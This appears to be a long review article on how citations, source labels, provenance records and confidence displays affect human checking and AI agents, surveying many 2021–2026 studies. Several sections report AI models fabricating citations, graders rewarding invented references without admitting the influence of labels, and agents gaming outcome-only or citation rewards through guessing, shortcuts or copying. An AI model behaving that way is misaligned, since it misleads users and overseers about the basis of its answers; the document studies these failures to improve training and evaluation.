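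Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, studied quoted evidence. Their 162 participants checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from popular-science articles, of which about 30% were wrong. One group had the full article. Another saw only the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer, as chosen by a conventional search program. The researchers report how often people accepted an answer and how often they were correct, and the percentages in the table follow from these. If b is the share of wrong answers that people accept, then

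accuracy − acceptance = 0.3 − 0.6b

With the passages, accuracy was 83.1% and acceptance 64.7%, so b is about 19%, and people rejected the other 81% of wrong answers.

The group with passages rejected more answers, both right and wrong. This looks like greater caution rather than a better ability to tell them apart, and the group's overall accuracy did not differ significantly from the 85.7% achieved with the full article. But participants with passages needed 28% less time per answer. The passages may have been less useful for checking lists and summaries, which depend on more of the article, but that difference could be due to chance. A third group, which read a model's explanation instead, was even faster but rejected only about 40% of the wrong answers by the same calculation.

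Everyone in that experiment had some evidence, so it cannot show how much passages help compared with no evidence. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) made that comparison. People judged claims correctly 59% of the time without evidence and 73% of the time with retrieved passages. Those with passages spent about two and a half minutes on each claim. Kim and colleagues note that the earlier study had only 16 participants per condition, but the gain was large.

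### Links between phrases

A reader given a passage still has to work out which words support which part of the answer. Some designs show this directly. *Traceable Text* (2024) presents links between individual phrases of a generated summary and the source text. *HoT* (2025) tested a related idea, in which the model marks the key facts in a question and the parts of its answer that use them, and the reader sees the matching parts highlighted.

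The experiment is close to the human half of the deletion test. The researchers took highlighted answers to arithmetic and reading questions and made a copy of each without the highlights. Half the answers were wrong. They gave 63 students either the highlighted or the plain versions to check, with a limit of two minutes per question. The highlights saved about 15 seconds per answer and led students to accept more right answers, but also many more wrong ones. A wrong calculation can use the right facts from the question, so highlighting those facts does not show that the reasoning is sound.

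Whether this counts as an improvement depends on how often the model is right. If p is the share of right answers, the unrounded figures give

ΔH = 5.7p − 17.4(1 − p)

in percentage points. This is positive only when p is above about 75%. For a model that is right 90% of the time, highlights would raise the share of correct judgements by about 3.4 points, while the share of errors that people miss would rise from 28% to 45%. *HoT* makes a similar argument in favour of the highlights, noting that models are usually right more often than wrong. The argument is weak if the purpose of checking is to catch the errors that remain. The students' scores also varied widely, so the exact break-even point is uncertain.

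### PaperTrail and the gap between doubt and action

An interface could instead draw attention to what is missing. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents one for researchers who ask questions about scientific papers. It splits the papers and the model's answer into separate claims, matches them, and shows which claims in the answer lack support and which claims in the papers the answer omits. Twenty-six researchers at NASA each used PaperTrail for one task and a simpler interface for another. In both tasks, they tried to improve a model-written draft of about 300 words about papers on Mars exploration.

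Participants trusted the model less after using PaperTrail, with an average of 3.68 out of 7 against 4.22 for the simpler interface. They did not edit the drafts more. The researchers measured reliance as

reliance = 1 − (word edits ÷ length of the longer text)

where 1 means that the participant left the draft unchanged, apart from minor words. The averages were 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, which is not a significant difference.

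Part of the reason may be that people who doubt a draft still need time to find out what is wrong with it. The researchers had suggested about twenty minutes per task, the system was slow, and participants rated PaperTrail as less usable. Over half mentioned the lack of time, and one said this had made them depend on the AI more than they otherwise would have.

The measure of reliance also has little to do with errors. A participant who corrects the one false number in a draft scores almost 1, much higher than one who rewrites every sentence but keeps the false number. The study therefore cannot show whether PaperTrail helped anyone catch mistakes. It also doesn't compare having quoted evidence with having none, because the simpler interface also showed the exact source text when a participant clicked on a highlighted sentence. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest showing simple links by default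 and the full breakdown only for complex or controversial questions. That might reduce clutter, but someone would still have to test it by counting errors.

### Which designs improve accuracy?

Retrieved passages and working links to good sources have both made people more accurate than they were with no evidence. Compared with full documents, passages have so far saved time without clearly improving accuracy. Random and irrelevant citations have only been shown to increase trust or votes. Highlights can improve the overall score even when people miss more errors.

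The links and passages in these experiments played no part in producing the answers. Kim and colleagues attached links from one product to answers from another, and Irons and colleagues used a search program to choose passages after the answers had been written. ΔA is therefore zero by design for the system that wrote the answers, while ΔH is positive for at least the links. This is close to the pattern of a component that serves mainly people, although an agent that could open the links before acting might also benefit from them.

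The results for highlights are nearly the reverse. *HoT* also compared five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, with and without an instruction to mark key facts. Marking them raised accuracy by an average of 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points on four broad types of task, and by 11 points on a set of puzzles and maths problems with easily overlooked conditions. Part of the gain comes from repeating the question, which the method requires. In a comparison across 17 benchmarks, repetition alone added about 0.5 points and the full method added 1.8. These models are now old, and they were answering single questions rather than acting as agents. Even so, highlighting helped the models answer correctly but made the students worse at noticing wrong answers.

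## Do agents take account of the sources behind what they read?

An agent that searches the web reads pages that already contain references, and it usually sees a source label for each page, such as the site's name or web address. People tend to trust text more when it has citations, even if they never open them. Agents might react the same way, or they might ignore the sources, in which case references and labels serve only people. Even if agents do react, ΔA is positive only if they make better choices as a result.

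### References inside a page

An early test came from Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They collected disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web pages that argued for each answer. A model then read one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", and had to answer using only those two. The researchers scored each paragraph by its win rate:

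win rate = comparisons in which the model gives the paragraph's answer ÷ all its comparisons

Each paragraph was compared with at least five opposing paragraphs, in both orders. A paragraph with six opponents, for example, appears in twelve comparisons, and if the model gives that paragraph's answer in nine of them, the paragraph's win rate is 75%.

The researchers then edited the paragraphs to see what would change the win rate. Compared with adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end, adding scientific references left the win rate unchanged or slightly lowered it. Stating at the top that the text was about the question raised it substantially. Wan and colleagues concluded that models relied too much on relevance and largely ignored features that people find important.

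However, the models were given only the text of each paragraph, without the page's web address, date or headings. Unless the text named its publisher, a model could not distinguish a news agency from a personal blog. The experiment therefore shows that the models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, gave little weight to references in anonymous text, but not how they would have treated a named source.

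### Named sources and repeated claims

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested named sources directly in *Whose Facts Win?*. They gave 13 open models two tables about the same fictional person, building or event. The tables disagreed on one detail, and the model had to choose between the two values. The sources were fictional too, so a model could tell that a source was a newspaper but could not recognise which one.

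Their measure compares the model's answer with and without the labels. If A is the value in the first table, then

source preference = P(A | tables with source labels) − P(A | tables without them)

Suppose one table says that Sarah Kim is Canadian and the other says she is Australian. Without labels, the model gives "Canadian" a probability of 0.50. When the researchers attribute the first table to a civil registry and mark the second "No source available", the probability rises to 0.80. The source preference is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, or 30 points. These probabilities are invented, but the result is close to the average of 29.6 points for Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model.

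For Gemma-3-4B, repetition shifted the average by 45.9 points. If the second table in the example appeared twice, still without a source, a shift of that size would lower the probability of "Canadian" from 0.80 to about 0.34, and the model would favour the unattributed answer because it was repeated.

All 13 models preferred attributed information to unattributed information. Eleven ranked governments and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. But when a table from one social media user appeared twice, every model favoured it over a government's table.

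The models responded mainly to the repetition of the table, not to the number of users it was attributed to. When two users each had their own copy, the average shift away from the government was 34 points. When the researchers named both users above a single copy, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government. Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking.

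An agent that processes invoices could easily run into this problem. The signed contract might state the price of $40 once, while an email thread repeats the supplier's figure of $44 in every reply. The models in this experiment had to answer immediately, without reasoning step by step, so a strong agent that can reason first may do better. Still, the results from Schuster and colleagues give developers a reason not to assume that labeling a document as the contract will outweigh the repetition of $44.

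### Agents that choose news, products and hotels

Real sources have reputations that models can learn in training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to choose one of three articles about each of 3,855 news events, drawn from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Many models, especially the larger ones, chose differently when they could see the outlets' names. Their choices changed again when the researchers swapped the names between articles, and right-leaning articles were chosen more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any outlet made little difference.

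Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested models in conditions closer to ordinary use. They ran 12 models as agents that wrote their own search queries, read up to ten results, and selected products, hotels or academic papers. Another model, which could not see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each item met. The researchers also rotated the results through every position in the list, because models may favour items near the top.

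Among items that met the same requirements, every model selected some sites more often than others, and these sites were largely the same across models. For example, ten of the 12 models favoured Booking.com, while six avoided Expedia.

These preferences could outweigh a better match to the request. In some pairs, one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected only one of them. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better item from an avoided one, the agent chose the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and types of search). It did so 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when it had no clear preference for either site.

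Preferred sites might also have better descriptions or other advantages, so Song and colleagues tested the labels separately. Hiding the addresses and site names narrowed the gap between preferred and avoided sites by about 12 percentage points on average. Hiding the web address alone accounted for most of this change. They also swapped the labels on pairs of items without changing the descriptions. In all 36 combinations of model and type of search, agents selected the same item more often under the preferred label. The difference ranged from 2.5 points for one model choosing hotels to 64.7 points for another choosing products.

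### Why the early and later results differ

The later experiments tested the name of the outlet that published the information, which is a different clue from a reference to a journal article in the middle of a paragraph. They also made it easier for the label to affect the choice. The paragraphs that Wan and colleagues used differed in how directly they addressed the question, whereas Schuster and colleagues made the two tables equally plausible, so even a small influence could determine which one was chosen.

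Khan and colleagues found stronger source preferences in larger models, and Song and colleagues found stronger ones in newer Qwen and Llama models than in older ones. This suggests that a model must have learned something about outlets and shops before it can favour any of them.

A newer study suggests that models no longer ignore references inside text either. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false claims with a real citation, an invented one or none. Every model made more errors on average with either kind of citation than with none. The prestige of the cited journal made almost no difference.

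The largest increase in errors, between 3 and 22 percentage points depending on the model, came when an invented citation accompanied a true claim. Simple deference to citations wouldn't explain this, since it should make models more likely to accept a true claim. In three of the models (Llama 3.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini), invented citations also reduced errors on false claims, and these three had the largest increases on true ones. They appear to have become more likely to reject a claim when it came with an invented citation, whether the claim was true or false. Khurana and colleagues suggest that a citation works as a credibility check in some model families and as an endorsement in others.

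It is still unclear how much of the change since 2024 is due to the models and how much to the labels. None of these studies ran old and new models on the same pages, with and without web addresses.

### Evidence or shortcut?

A source label is useful evidence if it adds information missing from the rest of the page and the model gives it roughly the right weight. A model that relies on the label instead of better information on the page is using it as a shortcut.

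Models sometimes seem to use evidence about sources sensibly. When Khan and colleagues attached journal names to papers, models selected health papers labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time, but computer vision papers with the same label only 19% of the time. The models apparently considered the journal's area of expertise as well as its fame.

Models can also learn whom to trust from a record of past accuracy. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026), six models read a log of river forecasts by two fictional villagers, one of whom was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. The models then rated how likely a new forecast was to be true. If high and low water are equally likely, the forecast should be about 90% likely to be true when the better forecaster endorses it and about 50% when the other does, a difference of 40 points (slightly less if one allows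 for the short record). The models' differences ranged from 15.5 to 41.1 points, so all six used the record, but some gave it much less weight than they should have.

Models make less use of differences in reliability between real news outlets. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a news outlet had given a different figure, and asked again. They used 132 news sites with published reliability scores. How far the models changed their answers barely correlated with an outlet's reliability (0.03) or popularity (0.07). Newer and larger models were no better at distinguishing reliable outlets.

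Limited information about the outlets' reliability explains only part of this. When the researchers asked the models to rate each outlet first, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published scores, so the models had some information about reliability. The size of the models' changes then correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but at only 0.09 with the published scores.

The difference between the tasks may explain why these effects are weak and the shopping agents' preferences are strong. Ashkinaze and colleagues had each model weigh one outlet's figure against an answer it had already given, and the figure was often wrong by a factor of two or three. A shopping agent compares several products that may all be acceptable, and it has not given an earlier answer. A label may be enough to decide a close choice but do little to make an implausible number more credible.

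Song and colleagues looked more closely at why labels affect shopping. When a product's price was missing, agents sometimes justified choosing a preferred shop by saying that it was usually cheap, a reasonable guess without better information. The researchers then added the same acceptable price to both products, which should have made the guess unnecessary. Missing prices explained much of the preference in Tulu-3-8B, a small open model, where the preferred shop's share of selections fell from 87.6% to 59.3%. They explained very little of it in the larger Qwen3.5-27B, where the share only fell from 96.4% to 93.6%.

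Training can create such a preference. The researchers invented pairs of shops and trained three small models on examples in which one shop in each pair had the better product 80% of the time. The models then chose between products that met the request equally well, so the shop's name was no longer useful evidence. They still chose the favored shop 70% to 75% of the time, compared with about 50% when neither shop had an advantage in training.

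However, some source preferences may be reasonable. The judge in this study considered only how well the title and a short description met the requirements in the user's request. A shopper may also care about fraud, returns and late delivery, and the shop's name gives some evidence about these even when the price is known. An agent that accepts a slightly worse match from a more dependable shop could be serving its user well. To find ΔA, researchers would have to measure how satisfied users were with the agent's choices when the labels were hidden and when they were shown.

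### Fake references and model graders

Developers often use models to grade other models' answers, so a grader that favors answers with references could reward the wrong one. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this authority bias in *Justice or Prejudice?* They test for it by adding an invented book reference to one of two answers and checking whether the grader changes its verdict.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found that GPT-4o-mini, unlike some early graders, did not favour answers with genuine references added. It often called the references unnecessary and gave this as a reason for a lower score.

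Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tried a harsher version on newer models. They took questions that invite common misconceptions and added invented citations and scholarly language to the wrong answers. The graders had to choose between a right and a wrong answer, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Grader | Right answer chosen | Right answer chosen after a warning |
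|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 91% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71% | 83% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51% | 75% |

The warning told graders to watch for this bias. The improvement suggests they could often recognise the right answer but did not discount the citations unless prompted. But the scores do not isolate the effect of the citations, because the researchers also had a model degrade the right answers.

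Yin and colleagues found that warning a grader in advance worked better than asking it to review its verdict afterwards. Of Claude's 106 wrong verdicts, the warning corrected 62 and the review corrected 28. In a typical failed review, Claude recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

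Graders cannot always rely on checking the references, either. *GhostCite* (2026) tested whether 13 models with web search could identify which of 100 references were valid. Half were valid, but the models averaged 38% accuracy, worse than guessing. The best model scored 56% by rejecting almost every reference, including 88% of the valid ones.

When a model grades answers, the reasons it gives may not show that a source label influenced it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) labelled answers as written by an expert, a person, a language model or an unknown author. Six older models tended to favour the answers in that order, but almost never mentioned the label when they explained their verdicts.

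The risk is greater if developers use the verdicts for training. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, built a simple grader that used only surface features of citations, not whether the cited works existed. It mainly rewarded the number of citations, as one would expect, since it couldn't check them. Real graders usually have much more information, but the result shows that a model could learn to write more references, real or not, if nobody checks them.

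### Records that agents keep for themselves

The labels discussed so far come from other people's pages or from experimenters, but agents can also keep their own provenance records. An agent's memory is usually text that software saves during one session and puts back into the model's context in a later one. A note such as "valves cost $40" could include a pointer to the contract it came from and the date the agent read it.

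This pointer could be useful even if no person ever sees it. The agent could reopen the contract before approving a large payment, and software could remove the note once an amendment replaces the contract. If pointers showed that five notes about a $44 price all came from the same email, software could merge them before the repetition influences the model. Schuster and colleagues point out that removing duplicates would solve the problem in their simple experiment, but that real documents are harder to deduplicate, and that doing so without regard to their sources would be inappropriate.

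Software developers keep similar records for code. Git, the most common system for tracking changes, stores who made each change and when, and coding agents such as Claude Code can add a line naming the AI as a co-author. People can use these records to assign responsibility or decide what to review. Another agent could use them, for example, to find the request that led to a change and avoid undoing it. But knowing that an AI wrote a function is weak evidence about whether it works, and running a test is usually more informative.

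A record can also mislead the agent that reads it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models checking code missed more problems after false assurances from an automated analysis, and instructions in the prompt did not reliably fix this. However, it also notes that graders given a wrong reference answer often ignore it. Like a false assurance, a note that an earlier agent has "verified" the price could stop the next agent from opening the contract, even if the earlier agent had read the wrong version.

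The result from Beaver, the medical-data harness, comes closest to a measured gain, but its provenance traces probably helped mainly during development, so it is not evidence that pointers help a finished agent remember or write code better. The other experiments described here show that models react to labels and records, but they do not measure whether pointers improve an agent's memory or code.

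A deletion test would give an agent notes from earlier sessions, some out of date, and compare its success with and without the pointers. It should also include a version in which ordinary software uses the pointers to remove old notes and the model never sees the pointers. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* includes a similar comparison, between graders that see two documents along with a record and a simple lookup in the same record. If the lookup does as well as the model, the agent needs the record, but the model may not need to read it.

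## Can training an agent to cite make it a better agent?

Earlier comparisons of answers with and without citations showed no consistent difference in accuracy, but none involved rewarding an agent for citing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score called a reward, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Rewarding citations could therefore change how an agent searches as well as how it writes up its findings.

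### References for human raters

Developers began training models to cite partly because people had to grade the answers. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (*WebGPT*, 2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web, follow links and quote passages from the pages it opened. They required these references so that raters could check whether a passage supported a claim instead of researching the claim from scratch, which takes more effort and makes raters less likely to agree.

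The raters compared pairs of answers, and about 16,000 of their comparisons went into training a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person will prefer. If r is the score it gives an answer, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest score. Raters preferred these to the same model's single answers 68% of the time. They also preferred them 56% of the time to answers by the people whose browsing the model had learned to imitate.

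In a further test, new raters compared WebGPT's answers with the top-voted answers on Reddit and preferred WebGPT's 69% of the time, even though the researchers had removed its references. The references had helped to train the system, but it is unclear how much they improved its answers, because nobody trained a version on ratings made without references.

WebGPT also used the quotations itself. After browsing, it received only the question and the passages it had saved, and wrote its answer from those. Without the passages, it would have had to answer from memory.

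DeepMind's GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), wrote each answer before the quotation supporting it, so the quotation could not help it write that answer. Quotations could still improve the final answer by affecting which one the user received. GopherCite produced up to 64 pairs of an answer and a quotation, and a reward model trained on human ratings picked the best pair. Both the raters and the reward model were given the quotation but not the rest of the source.

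On 115 factual questions, raters found 50% of the model's first answers both plausible and supported by the quotation. This rose to 80% when the reward model selected the best of 64 answers. The system could reply "I don't know" when even the best answer and quotation scored poorly. When it declined just under a third of the questions, 90% of its remaining answers were plausible and supported.

Some of this gain may come from better quotations for the same answers, since the measure requires both the answer and the quotation to be good. GopherCite also showed no improvement on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Menick and colleagues explain that a quotation can fully support a false answer, for instance if it comes from a page about a fictional world.

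### Rewarding only the right answer

Human ratings are expensive, and developers of search agents have often replaced them with an outcome-only reward, which is 1 if the agent's final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. This reward gives the agent no direct incentive to cite. The training prompt in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) even includes the instruction to answer "without detailed illustrations", with "Beijing" as an example.

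BrowseComp, a popular test of web search, scores agents the same way. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes it as 1,266 questions that are hard to solve but have short, easily verified answers. One question describes a spy through a long list of clues about the spy's spouse, their child and a book review, then asks for the nationality of a journalist whom the spy helped with a novel. The answer is "Australian", and an agent that guesses it scores the same as one that identifies everyone involved.

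Guessing also carries no penalty under this reward, since a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earn 0. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small search agent with an outcome-only reward. It declined to answer only 1.2% of questions, although about 44% of its answers were wrong.

An agent can also reach a correct answer through poor research. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about who took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. The clues lead from a charity to a hospital, then to the hospital's city, the city's bus station, a highway and finally the road. An agent rewarded only for correct answers gave the right one, "St. Lawrence Parks Commission", but it had worked from the last few clues. It never identified the hospital, and its reasoning suggested that the city was Ottawa, when it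 was Kingston, Ontario. That reward would give this attempt full marks and so encourage the same shortcut on other questions.

### How citation-aware rubric rewards work

To discourage such shortcuts, Zhang, Lv and colleagues developed citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR). A rubric is a list of criteria for grading. Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts, with placeholders for the people, places and things that the agent has to find. One fact in the example might be "Hospital X moved to the site of college Y". After each attempt, another model, acting as a judge, checks the facts with some help from ordinary software:

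1. **Is everything in the fact identified?** The agent's final response must name both the hospital and the college.
2. **Do the cited pages support it?** Software collects what the agent read from the pages it cited, up to a limit of 20, and the judge decides whether this text supports the whole fact.
3. **Is it connected to the answer?** Software starts from the agent's answer and moves between supported facts that mention the same thing. A fact about the hospital counts only if such a chain links it to the road's new owner.

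The fact score F is the share of facts that pass all three checks. The full reward combines it with the outcome:

R = (1 − α) × O + α × O × (F ÷ F_max)

O is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. F_max is the highest fact score among a group of attempts at the same question. α is the weight given to the facts, which was 0.3 in the main experiments.

Suppose an agent gives the right answer, 2 of the 5 facts pass, and the best fact score in the group is 0.8. Then F is 0.4, F ÷ F_max is 0.5, and

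R = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.85

A right answer with no passing facts earns 0.7. A wrong answer earns 0, however well the agent supports it.

The difference between 0.7 and 1 matters because training compares the attempts within each group. If four attempts are all correct, an outcome-only reward scores each one 1, and the model learns nothing from the comparison. If the mixed reward scores them 1, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.7, training makes the first attempt more likely and the last less likely.

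### Results

Zhang, Lv and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter and a 30-billion-parameter model with each reward. Both models had already learned to search by imitating a stronger model. The table shows the percentage of questions the larger model answered correctly with a context limit of 128,000 tokens, twice the limit used in training.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome-only reward | Mixed reward |
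|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 20.5 | 18.9 | 24.8 |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 24.7 | 26.1 | 33.3 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 54.3 | 52.0 | 57.7 |
| GAIA (text only) | 50.8 | 51.1 | 56.3 |

The mixed reward beat the outcome-only reward on all four tests at both model sizes, by an average of 6.0 points for this model and 8.0 points for the smaller one. The comparison is only between rewards. Both models are small by current standards, and OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had already scored 49.7 on BrowseComp.

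The gap was smaller, at 2.6 points for the larger model, when the context was limited to the 64,000 tokens used in training. This may be because the agent trained with the outcome-only reward learned to stop searching early, so it gained little from a longer context. Its number of tool calls eventually declined as training continued, while under the mixed reward the number fell at first and then kept rising. On the question about the spy, the outcome-only agent stopped after 37 rounds and guessed "American". The agent trained with the mixed reward took 54 rounds, identified the people involved and answered correctly.

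The BrowseComp questions that the larger model got right under every kind of training contained 10.1 facts on average. The outcome-only agent's responses satisfied all three checks for 4.0 of these facts, and the mixed-reward agent's for 5.2. So even with the mixed reward, correct answers came with an adequate chain of evidence for only about half of the facts.

### How much of the gain comes from citing?

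The mixed reward gives credit for working through every clue and connecting the findings, as well as for citing pages that support them. Zhang, Lv and colleagues removed parts of the reward and retrained the smaller model. The averages below cover the same four tests, with the longer context.

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 28.7 |
| Full mixed reward | 36.6 |
| Without the identification check | 34.3 |
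| Without the connection check | 31.9 |
| Fact score also paid for wrong answers | 27.1 |

Without the connection check, more than half of the gain disappeared, because the agent learned to collect things that matched individual facts but had nothing to do with its answer. Rewarding supported facts even when the answer was wrong was more harmful still and made the agent slightly worse than the outcome-only version. The reward for supported facts therefore helped only as an addition to the main goal of finding the answer.

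None of these versions removes only the citation check. A useful comparison would have the judge check each fact against everything the agent had read, whether or not the agent cited it. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from rewarding thorough research, and the citations would only help the model judge find the evidence, as WebGPT's references did for human graders.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, came closer to isolating the effect of rewarding citations. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write research reports, using a rubric for the content and a separate reward for citations that support their claims. Partway through, they split one training run in two and kept the citation reward in only one branch. They report that the two branches performed comparably.

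The citation reward therefore made little difference to overall performance at that stage. But both branches had already trained with it for 650 steps, so the result does not show how the model would have performed if it had never received that reward. The content rubric may also have encouraged much of the same thorough research that CaRR's facts encourage.

In the main run, Shao and colleagues switched the citation reward off after 650 steps because it had stopped improving performance and checking citations greatly slowed training. They switched it back on for the last 650 of the 4,000 steps because the citations had got worse. If good citations had done much to raise the model's other rewards, training on those rewards would have encouraged the model to keep producing them. The decline suggests that good citations mainly helped readers and graders.

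DR Tulu's format puts the source's identifier before the claim, so the model selects a source and then writes what that source supports. GopherCite uses the reverse order. Citing first could help the model, but the experiment could not test whether the order matters because both branches used this format.

Two other projects reward agents for how they handle sources. Zhang, Fan and colleagues include a reward for citation quality, but their main experiments vary only the reward for admitting ignorance. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) trains graders to consider whether sources are independent and how an agent handles conflicts between them. Training a search agent with one of these graders raised its average grade for using evidence, as scored by an independent judge, from 2.83 to 4.19. This is a large improvement in research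 practice, but the grade does not measure whether the agent's answers are right, and the paper argues for measuring the two separately.

No one has reported removing the citations from an agent already trained to cite. CaRR's agents write a cited explanation before their short answer, which might help them notice a mistake. But they write it after they have finished searching, so if the benefit of the training comes from better search habits, they would keep it after a developer switched the citations off.

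### When nobody checks the citations

CaRR's judge reads the text of the cited pages, so an invented web address earns no reward. Rewarding the number of citations alone, as the score from Naboulsi's simple grader would, could teach a model to make them up. Naboulsi's study, which set out its predictions before collecting data, also tested whether trained models behave as if they had learned to do this.

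Naboulsi put 900 legal, medical and academic questions to 12 open models without search tools. The models came from three families, with four stages of training from each. The first stage was the base model, trained only to predict text. Models from the later stages had also gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

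Asking for at least two academic citations raised the share of answers containing a fabricated citation from 34% to 74% in the post-trained models. In the base models, the share fell from 9% to 1%, largely because they stopped citing. A base model from a fourth family, added later, fabricated more when asked for citations. Longer answers explain only part of the increase in the post-trained models. With prompts that required similar length but didn't mention sources, about 45% of their answers contained a fabricated citation.

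These figures are uncertain because a language model did much of the checking. In a sample that Naboulsi checked by hand, about 22% of the citations classed as fabricated were not fabricated. Errors of that size would not easily explain a rise from 34% to 74%.

It is less clear whether rewards caused the fabrication. Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase it most for questions with a real but obscure source, where a model is unlikely to remember the source but an invented one would look convincing. Fabrication on these questions rose from 5% to 57%, but it rose no more than on the others, and adding three more models gave the same result. Most of the increase had also appeared by the end of the first stage of post-training, in which models imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. The models may simply have learned to follow instructions, and a model that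 must provide two citations but cannot look them up will often invent them. Naboulsi concludes that rewards are a possible but unproven cause.

A search agent has less need to invent sources because it has real pages to cite, but its training can still reward the wrong behaviour. Shao and colleagues describe how a model can raise its citation score by copying retrieved text word for word, though their rubric can penalise copying that is detected. Nakano and colleagues worried that training would favour references that raters find convincing over a fair selection of the evidence. A judge that only checks whether the cited pages support a claim would miss this, because the missing evidence is on pages the agent did not cite.

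CaRR limits the damage by giving no reward for a wrong answer, but this requires a question with a known answer, and a research report on a disputed subject has none. For such cases, Nakano and colleagues suggest methods such as debate, in which models learn to find evidence both for and against a claim.

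## Do people judge better when shown how unsure the system is?

Unlike a citation, an uncertainty display gives people no evidence to check. It can still help if the system is less sure of its wrong answers than its right ones and people respond sensibly to the difference.

### Displays and the numbers behind them

The invoice assistant could show a percentage, hedge in words ("fairly sure"), highlight the words it is least sure of, or decline to answer. Refusals are hard to interpret because systems also decline for other reasons. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to recall particular words from well-known books, and most refusals were about copyright.

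*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three common sources for the uncertainty number that a system displays. One is token probabilities. A model gives each possible next token a probability, and software can record the probability of the token the model chose. If "44" had a probability of 0.8, its uncertainty is 0.2. This takes little computation, but it measures how likely the wording was, and a word can score low just because a synonym would have worked as well. These probabilities are also unavailable for many commercial models.

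Another source of confidence scores is agreement among repeated samples. If the model answers the same question ten times and seven answers mean the same thing, its confidence is 70%. This takes more computation, and a mistake the model makes every time gets a confidence of 100%.

Developers can also ask any model to state its confidence, but the number it gives is just more generated text. According to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), stated confidence depends more on how committed the model is to its answer than on whether the answer is right.

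Different ways of measuring a model's confidence can give very different results. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), a model chose puzzle pieces from a person's descriptions and was right 53% of the time. Its token probabilities implied an average confidence of 97%. When the researchers asked it separately how likely each piece was, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 44 percentage points to 15.

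### Calibration

A system's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often its answers are right. Of 100 answers marked 80% sure, 80 should be right. If only 60 are, the system is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Researchers summarise this in one number by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose the same system also marks 100 answers 60% sure, and 60 of them are right. The gaps are 20 and 0 percentage points, so the calibration error is 10 points.

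To guide checking, a system needs discrimination as well as good calibration. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A system that is right about 90 invoices out of 100 could mark every answer 90% sure and be perfectly calibrated, but the accountant wouldn't know which ten to check. A common measure of discrimination is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% by chance.

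### How well calibrated are current models?

ConfidenceBench uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better. An answer marked 80% sure scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

On 200 multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both averaged a score of 0.103, where lower is better. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always said "25% sure" would average 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, had the worst score, 0.367.

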